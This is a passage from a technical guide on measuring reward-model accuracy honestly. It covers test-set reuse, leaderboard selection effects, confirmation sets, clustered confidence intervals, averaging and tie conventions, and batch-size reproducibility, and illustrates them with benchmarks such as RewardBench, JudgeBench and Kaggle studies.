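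With a suitable step, the error in the displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability, however the developer chooses the k submissions. This again assumes independent examples, and also that each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, finds that the test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With 100 submissions, the Ladder's formula limits the error to about 33 points for 1,000 pairs and 7 points for 100,000, so this guarantee is also too weak to be useful for most reward-model tests.

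Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose, which displays a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference. In the earlier comparison of two reward models on 1,000 pairs, that would be 1.09 points. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition under this rule, and the top ten hardly changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the replay shows that the Ladder preserves a ranking that was already sound, but not that it prevents overfitting. In a simulated majority-vote attack with 4,000 test labels, the Ladder resisted overfitting much better than Kaggle's usual scoring. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that still lets participants overfit severely when the test set is small.

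A developer working alone can follow the same rule by ignoring any improvement smaller than one paired standard error. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people already do something like this, which may partly explain why reusing a test set often causes less trouble than the theory allows.

### Two-way choices are the easiest to overfit

The number of possible answers to each test item also affects how much harm reuse can do. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied test sets of n items with m possible labels, where a developer sees the accuracy of k adaptively chosen models. Ignoring constants, the largest possible bias is

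max{ √(k log n/(mn)), k log n/n }

The first term is larger when k is small compared with n/m. In that range, it takes at least about m/2 times as many models to cause the same bias with m labels as with two. This is partly because knowing an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are only two options, but leaves 999 possibilities if there are 1,000.

Preference pairs are the easiest items to overfit because they have only two possible answers. Best-of-four items, which RewardBench 2 mostly uses, should be somewhat harder. The formula implies that producing the same bias would take at least twice as many models as with pairs, and the best efficient attack that Feldman and colleagues found would need about four times as many.

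Their theory assumes that the attacker starts out knowing nothing about the labels. A good reward model is already nearly certain about many pairs, so overfitting is mostly limited to the doubtful ones. They suggest that, in practice, n should be the number of hard items and m the number of plausible labels for each. They tried this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50,000 test images. Their best attack started from a good classifier and considered only its top few categories for each image. It raised measured accuracy by about 3% after 5,000 queries. Preference pairs have only two possible labels, so they don't need this narrowing, and their test sets are usually much smaller.

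### Evidence from image classification and Kaggle

The attacks show what someone could do on purpose. Studies of ordinary research in the 2010s found much less harm.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Researchers had been tuning models on both benchmarks for almost a decade. The team collected new images from the same sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then tested a wide range of old and new models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

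Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The rankings hardly changed, and the better models, which were generally the later ones, lost less accuracy. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.11 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the model ranked 30th fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If reuse had caused these drops, the later models should have lost more accuracy, because researchers had developed them after seeing more results on the old test sets.

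Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest ImageNet candidates, they recovered almost exactly the original accuracies. Reuse is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drops, but the larger effect of difficulty could still hide a small effect of reuse.

Kaggle competitions avoid that problem because the old and new test sets come from the same random split. Kaggle scores every submission on a public part of the test data during the competition, then ranks participants by their scores on a private part, on which they got no feedback. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, most closely in the 34 that used accuracy. Public and private accuracy were close in nearly all of the 34. Even among the top 10% of submissions,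 which had probably adapted most to the public data, the gaps were usually under about one percentage point. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were more common among these submissions than among the rest, so there may have been some overfitting.

The exceptions matter for preference data. One competition had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective size was far smaller. Another had just 90 public test examples, and in a third the public and private data came from different distributions. The public test sets in the four most popular competitions had between 3,171 and more than 500,000 examples, while many reward-model tests have 1,000 to 3,000 pairs, drawn from a smaller number of prompts. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy was often lower on test data than on validation data,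 especially for datasets of around 1,000 examples or fewer.

Deliberate tuning can also move a competitor up a public ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the private one.

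### Selection on public leaderboards

Kaggle's private data removes most of the incentive to overfit. But on many AI leaderboards, the public score is the final result, and developers may choose which of their scores to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that had submitted its own models, but they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on their account of other companies.

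The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so noise alone could explain the 17-point gap. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Correlation between the copies' scores would not reduce this bias much, because each copy faces different voters and prompts, whereas reward models on a fixed benchmark all judge the same pairs.

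Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden versions would make a published lead unconvincing, given different assumed correlations between versions. Under the correlations in the paper, 27 related versions require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

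Their approach applies to the earlier comparison, in which reward model A led B by two points on 1,000 pairs. That lead is 1.83 standard errors, which exceeds the 1.64 threshold for a one-sided 5% test. But if A was the better of only two versions, and the two versions were no more alike than each was to B, the threshold rises to 1.92 and the lead no longer passes.

The correlation has to be computed for the score that decides the ranking. In one family of language models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all test items but only 0.46 for the benchmark's actual score. That score gave equal weight to a test of 1,319 items and one of 14,042, and most of its sampling noise came from the smaller test. A reward-model benchmark that averages over categories of unequal size has the same problem.

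There is much less evidence about reward-model leaderboards. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the ImageNet or Kaggle studies for them. Models score lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but the two benchmarks differ in questions and format, so the drop doesn't show that reusing the test set inflated the earlier scores.

Some published reward-model results do involve selection, though. For its new models, *RewardBench 2* reports the best score across training settings and random seeds for each combination of base model and training data. Franzone and colleagues chose whichever of eleven configurations scored highest on the 373 test pairs of ContextualJudgeBench. If all eleven had been equally good and any two disagreed on 12% of the pairs, the highest score would be about two points too high. The actual bias depends on how much the configurations differed, which a reader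 could estimate from the results on individual pairs.

### Choosing on one set and confirming on another

A confirmation set removes selection bias from the final accuracy estimate, as long as nobody uses it to make choices. It works after any number of adaptive decisions and needs no special algorithm.

1. Divide the source examples into training, validation and confirmation sets before training anything. Store the confirmation labels where the usual evaluation scripts can't read them.
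2. Make every choice on the validation set, including when to stop training, how to mix the data, how to truncate long texts and how to treat ties.
3. Keep a log of every candidate whose validation score anyone saw, including abandoned ones, with its outcome on each pair. The log gives k and q for the bias formula.
4. Fix the protocol, which should name the exact model file, the test pairs, the accuracy measure, the method for the interval and any planned comparisons. Record a hash of it, as Kirin did.
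5. Score the confirmation set once and report the result, even if it is disappointing. If the scoring script turns out to have a bug, fix it, run it again and disclose both results. If the developer changes the model after seeing the score, the set has become validation data.
6. Afterwards, move the used pairs into the validation set and collect new ones for the next confirmation.

If a developer scores several finalists on the confirmation set and reports only the best score, some of the bias returns. With three equally good finalists that disagree on 5% of 1,000 pairs, the bias is about 0.4 percentage points. The developer can avoid this by reporting all three scores, or by choosing one finalist on validation data first.

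Researchers can also set aside part of a public benchmark for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for AI judges, used 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 categories for development and tested on the rest. Like Lin and colleagues' confirmation data, this split keeps development choices separate from the final test, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable with those on the full benchmark.

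New test pairs may be harder or easier than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found, so developers who refresh a test set should score at least one older model on both versions. If the older model's accuracy falls by four points and the new model's by six, only the extra two points could reflect tuning to the old set. Both drops should be reported with confidence intervals.

Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboard organizers reduce selection by publishing every submitted score permanently and limiting each developer to a few private versions, for example three at a time. Organizers of a reward-model benchmark could also keep a set of pairs private and use it for the final ranking, as Kaggle does.

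### When no untouched data remain

Many developers realise they need a confirmation set only after using all their data to make choices. The best remedy is to collect a small new set. Even 300 independent pairs give an interval of about ±5.2 points at 70% accuracy, narrow enough to reveal a large bias but not one of a point or two.

If that is impossible, the developer should call the figure a validation accuracy and say how many candidates they compared. For a fixed list of candidates, the formula with k and q gives a rough upper limit on the expected bias, which is smaller when the candidates differ in quality. For example, a developer who picked the best of 20 checkpoints on 1,000 pairs, with 5% disagreement between them, could write that selection may have raised the reported accuracy by up to about 0.9 points on average. If the pairs are related, the developer should multiply this limit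 by the square root of the design effect for differences between models.

Another option is to report a wider interval. With 20 candidates, using a 99.75% interval for each instead of the usual 95% gives at least a 95% chance that all 20 intervals, including the winner's, contain the true values. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the interval widens from ±2.8 to ±4.4 points. The winner's interval is still centred too high, but it is wide enough to allow for that.

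The developer can also split the used test set in half by prompt, choose the best candidate on one half, score it on the other, and average the scores over a few hundred random splits. The average estimates how accurate a model chosen this way tends to be, although each choice uses only half the data and the chosen model may vary between splits.

None of these corrections works for adaptive choices. If the developer designed the last ten candidates after studying results on the whole test set, both halves influenced all ten, so splitting the test set afterwards can't remove the bias. The developer should then describe how they used the test results and say that the remaining bias is unknown.

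## Writing up the result

Readers of a results section see only what the developer wrote down, and a bare percentage hides the split, the clusters and the choices behind it. Take an invented reward model called Heron, whose developers wrote this:

> Heron reaches 73.0% accuracy on 3,000 held-out preference pairs, significantly better than our previous model (71.4%, p = 0.01).

Both accuracies are correct, but the claim of significance is not. A better version uses the same data:

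> We want Heron to score replies to new prompts from users of our English-language writing assistant. We sampled 5,000 such prompts. For each one, an annotator ranked four replies from our current language model without ties, giving six pairs per prompt. We assigned whole prompts to training (4,000), validation (500) and confirmation (500). After normalisation, no prompt or reply occurs in more than one set. We compared 14 candidates on the validation set, including three seeds of the final recipe, which scored 72.6%, 73.1% and 73.6%. We then scored the best seed once on the confirmation set, one text at a time and without truncation. It got 2,190 of 3,000 pairs right, or 73.0% (95% interval 70.6% to 75.4%, resampling prompts), with no tied scores. Our previous model, which was not trained on any of these prompts, got 71.4% of the same pairs right. The difference is 1.6 points (−0.2 to 3.4),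 so we cannot yet say that Heron is more accurate. A second annotator re-ranked the replies to 100 confirmation prompts and agreed with the first on 441 of 600 pairs (73.5%). We release both models' scores for every reply.

The p-value in the first version came from McNemar's test, which assumes independent pairs. Heron alone was right on 204 pairs and the previous model alone on 156, so an interval that ignores which pairs share a prompt would run from 0.4 to 2.8 points. But the differences between the models are correlated at 0.2 within a prompt, which doubles the variance of the estimated gain and widens the interval enough to include zero. Heron may well be better, but its developers would need about 1,220 test prompts instead of 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.6 points.

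### What to report, and what it costs

| Item | What it lets the reader do | When to include it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | See whose prompts, responses and judgments the figure describes | Always | A sentence |
| How the pairs arose | Spot shared responses, edited text and dropped ties | Always | A sentence |
| Unit of the split | Tell new prompts from new pairings of old ones | Always | A few words |
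| Numbers of pairs and independent groups | Widen an interval that ignored clusters | Always | One count |
| Groups that cross the split | Judge how much memorization could help | Always | One count |
| Overlap search and its matching rule | Decide whether to trust a benchmark score | For public benchmarks | A text search, plus reading the matches |
| Scoring conventions | Reproduce the figure | Always | A sentence or two |
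| Accuracy with a clustered interval | See the sampling error | Always | A short script |
| Paired difference from a baseline | Decide which model is better | For claims to beat another model | One scoring run |
| Number of seeds | Separate a good method from a lucky run | For claims about a training method | One training run per seed |
| Number of candidates tried | Estimate the selection bias | Always | A log kept during development |
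| Label agreement | Tell a weak model from noisy labels | For claims about how much room is left to improve | $60 to $420 for 600 pairs |
| Outcome of every pair | Run comparisons that the developer left out | For published comparisons | A small file |

The price of label agreement uses the Skywork team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

All this should add little work, because the items that every report needs are mostly facts the developer already has or counts that a script can produce from the data files. Scoring a baseline also takes little compute. Heron trained on 16,000 replies, and the confirmation set has 2,000. If a training step takes about three times as much compute as scoring the same text, running the previous model on the confirmation set takes about 4% of the compute of one training run.

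Extra seeds require the most additional compute, since two more runs triple the amount needed to train the final recipe. A developer who can't run them can claim that this particular model is accurate without making a claim about the method. Holding data back also leaves less for other uses, and Heron's confirmation set took a tenth of the prompts.

The privacy of the data is a weak reason for withholding outcomes. A file can list a random ID for each prompt, an ID for each response and the scores without including any text, and anyone could use it to recompute the clustered interval or compare the two models.

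Most of this can go in an appendix. The items that most often change a reader's conclusion fit on one line of a results table: "73.0% (70.6–75.4), 3,000 pairs from 500 prompts, split by prompt".

### Averaging over pairs or over categories

Two developers can score the same model on the same pairs and publish different accuracies because they average differently. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, divide into 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Liu and colleagues computed accuracy in each category and averaged the four figures. The official score is the average over all pairs, as Wang points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The choice decides whether the Skywork 40M model beats OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting:

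| | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Average over categories | Average over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 40M | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% | 80.9% |

The last column comes from the category figures, which correspond to 286 and 283 correct pairs. Wang's own run of the Skywork model gave 82%, and the JudgeBench leaderboard lists 80.9% for o3-mini. In this case the official rule favors Skywork, so the team's mistake made its own model look worse.

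Neither ranking is reliable. The category counts imply that the models disagree on at least 37 pairs. Even with only 37 disagreements, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.9 ± 3.4 points in Skywork's favor when averaging over pairs, and 2.8 ± 3.4 points in o3-mini's favor when averaging over categories.

An average over pairs measures accuracy on whatever mix of categories the dataset happens to contain. An average over categories gives each skill equal weight, which makes sense if the mix is arbitrary, but it gives small categories a lot of influence. *RewardBench 2* takes an unweighted average of six domains. Two of them, precise instruction following and questions with several right answers, contain only 262 of the 1,865 items (14%). If we treat every item as independent and simply right or wrong, those two domains contribute about 63% of the sampling variance in the average for the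 top model in the paper's results.

In the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues weight most sections by number of prompts, but give mathematics and code equal weight within the reasoning section and count the older preference test sets at half weight. So one chat pair counts 5.5 times as much as one coding pair. ArmoRM, the top model in the paper, scores 89.0 with this weighting and would score 90.8 without the older test sets.

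A developer should use the benchmark's official averaging rule when comparing with published scores. They should also report the accuracy and number of pairs for every category, so that readers can compute the average with either categories or pairs weighted equally.

### Ties, order and length

RewardBench counts a win only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. JudgeBench has a stricter rule for language models that compare two responses directly. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Guessing at random each time yields 25%, while a reward model that gives each response a random score still gets 50%, because its verdict doesn't depend on the order. Both kinds of model appear in the same results tables, despite their different chance levels.

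The rule for combining results from the two orders can greatly change the reported accuracy. Averaging the scores over both orders gave Kirin's order-sensitive evaluator an accuracy of 64.7%, but JudgeBench's rule would give it about 19%. The first figure measures how well the evaluator judges content, and the second measures how often someone could rely on its verdict without knowing the order.

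When a language model trained with DPO serves as the reward model, its score for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens, and some developers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which can change which response scores higher. For example, suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a total of 10, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a total of 4. The chosen response has the higher total, but the rejected one has the higher average, at 0.08 per token against 0.05. An ordinary reward model outputs one number for the whole text, so developers don't have to choose between a total and an average.

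Prompt wording is another convention for models that judge in words. *RewardBench 2* prompts each of these models both to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response separately, then reports the better result. This is reasonable for showing what a model can do, but it involves a small amount of selection on the test set, and ordinary reward models don't get the better of two results.

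### The same model at different batch sizes

Accuracy can change even when the model, the pairs and the scoring rule stay the same. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran RewardBench's software on the reward model Beaver-7B-cost and changed only the batch size, the number of texts processed together. Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

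In an investigation using 985 prompts from UltraFeedback, the RewardBench developers found that truncation sometimes removed the end-of-text marker, where many reward models produce their score. Padding, the filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length, could also interfere. They turned truncation off, moved the padding to the start of the text, and reran several models. They also tested Beaver with the correct chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user.

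| Reward model and settings | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, wrong template, before the fixes | 43.1% | 47.7% | – |
| Beaver, wrong template, after the fixes | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| Beaver, correct template, after the fixes | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B, after the fixes | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| A strong, correctly implemented model, after the fixes | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

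The fixes removed most of the variation. Some remains because low-precision arithmetic gives slightly different results when the computer arranges the same calculation differently, and a tiny change in score is enough to reverse a close pair. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable for most accuracy results. It hypothesizes that models with larger score differences are more stable, but this small experiment doesn't support that. The strong model had by far the largest average difference, yet its accuracy still moved by 1.1 points, slightly more than Beaver's did with the correct template.

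The DeBERTa models had a bug. When the developers gave one of them five copies of the same text in one batch, it returned scores from −1.98 to −2.74 instead of five identical scores. This test takes a minute and needs no labels.

A confidence interval computed by resampling the pairs doesn't cover variation from scoring settings such as batch size, because it reuses the scores from one run. Developers should score all the models in a comparison with the same settings, repeat the scoring at a second batch size, and report how much the accuracy changed. If it changed by a percentage point, a one-point lead over another model is weak evidence that the leading model is more accurate.

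### What the main benchmarks publish

None of the main accuracy tables for RewardBench, RewardBench 2, PPE (Frick and colleagues) or RMB (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a confidence interval. RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Benchmark | Test items | Prompts | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs, plus about 17,200 from older test sets | Up to 2,985 for the main pairs | Weighted average of sections |
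| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 items, mostly best-of-four | 1,865 | Unweighted average of six domains |
| PPE, human preferences | 16,038 comparisons before dropping ties | Not given separately from comparisons | Share of pairs |
| PPE, correctness | Five pairs per prompt, about 12,800 | 2,555 | Average of five tests |
| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-N lists | 3,197 | Average of four accuracies |

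The prompt counts matter most for PPE's correctness pairs and for RMB, which have five or more pairs per prompt. If outcomes for pairs that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the intervals for both should be about 35% to 40% wider than the plain formula gives. RewardBench may also have fewer independent groups than its table suggests, because its 984 coding pairs probably repeat 164 problems in six programming languages. That would lower the number of groups to about 2,165.

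Even basic counts are sometimes inconsistent. The RMB paper gives 3,197 prompts in total, but its 2,134 helpfulness prompts and 1,021 harmlessness prompts add up to 3,155. *RewardBench 2* gives both 1,865 and 1,876. The differences are too small to affect a confidence interval, but someone reproducing the score would want to know which items are missing.

Lambert and colleagues released the score of every text in RewardBench, so anyone can compute confidence intervals and paired differences. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4, which labelled RMB, agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs in a sample. Frick and colleagues give confidence intervals for the language models they trained, but not for the accuracy of the reward models.

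Papers differ in how they handle overlap. *RewardBench 2* searches twenty other evaluations for overlapping prompts, which guards against shared prompts distorting comparisons with those evaluations but doesn't show whether a particular reward model trained on the same prompts. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is possible and propose collecting new votes. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues report accuracy at three difficulty levels and the average of the three, without confidence intervals.

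Benchmarks test finished models, so developers have to report the variation between seeds themselves.

Reward model benchmarks follow no common reporting standard. Miller recommends clustered standard errors and paired differences for language-model tests, which covers much of what is missing. REFORMS, a general checklist for research that uses machine learning, includes leakage and uncertainty. Neither was written for preference pairs, so developers still have to decide how to report shared responses, tied scores and swapped order.

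### Does higher accuracy mean a better language model?

Accuracy predicts results fairly well when the reward model only has to pick among finished responses. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average test results. This evidence is somewhat weaker than 113 independently trained models would provide, because the team trained many of them from a few base models and datasets.

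The link is weaker in reinforcement learning. The same team trained language models with 17 reward models, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest. The team therefore advises developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

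Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train language models with DPO, then let the public vote on the results. Of the measures they tried on human preference data, accuracy best predicted the votes, with a reported overall correlation of 77%. With only nine reward models, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for the many measures they compared. They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, which is another reason to publish accuracy by category.

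The choice of test set can matter as much as the choice of reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the cultural benchmark CARE explained more than 60%.

This is partly because accuracy counts all errors equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of reinforcement learning and find that an error's effect depends on what the language model tends to write. An error on a response that the model almost never produces has almost no effect, and some errors even help. If the model often writes a mediocre answer and rarely the best one, accurate rewards can draw it towards the mediocre answer and stall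 progress for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score steers the language model away from it. Measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually correlated better with the results of RLHF than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Reward models that explain their verdicts can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of these verdicts only weakly predicted results after RLHF. A score that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset, though *R-Align* itself proposed that score.

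A developer who wants to claim that a reward model will improve a particular language model should test the reward model on that language model's responses. Having it choose among 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts takes much less compute than a full training run. The report should name the language model, because the result may not hold for another one.
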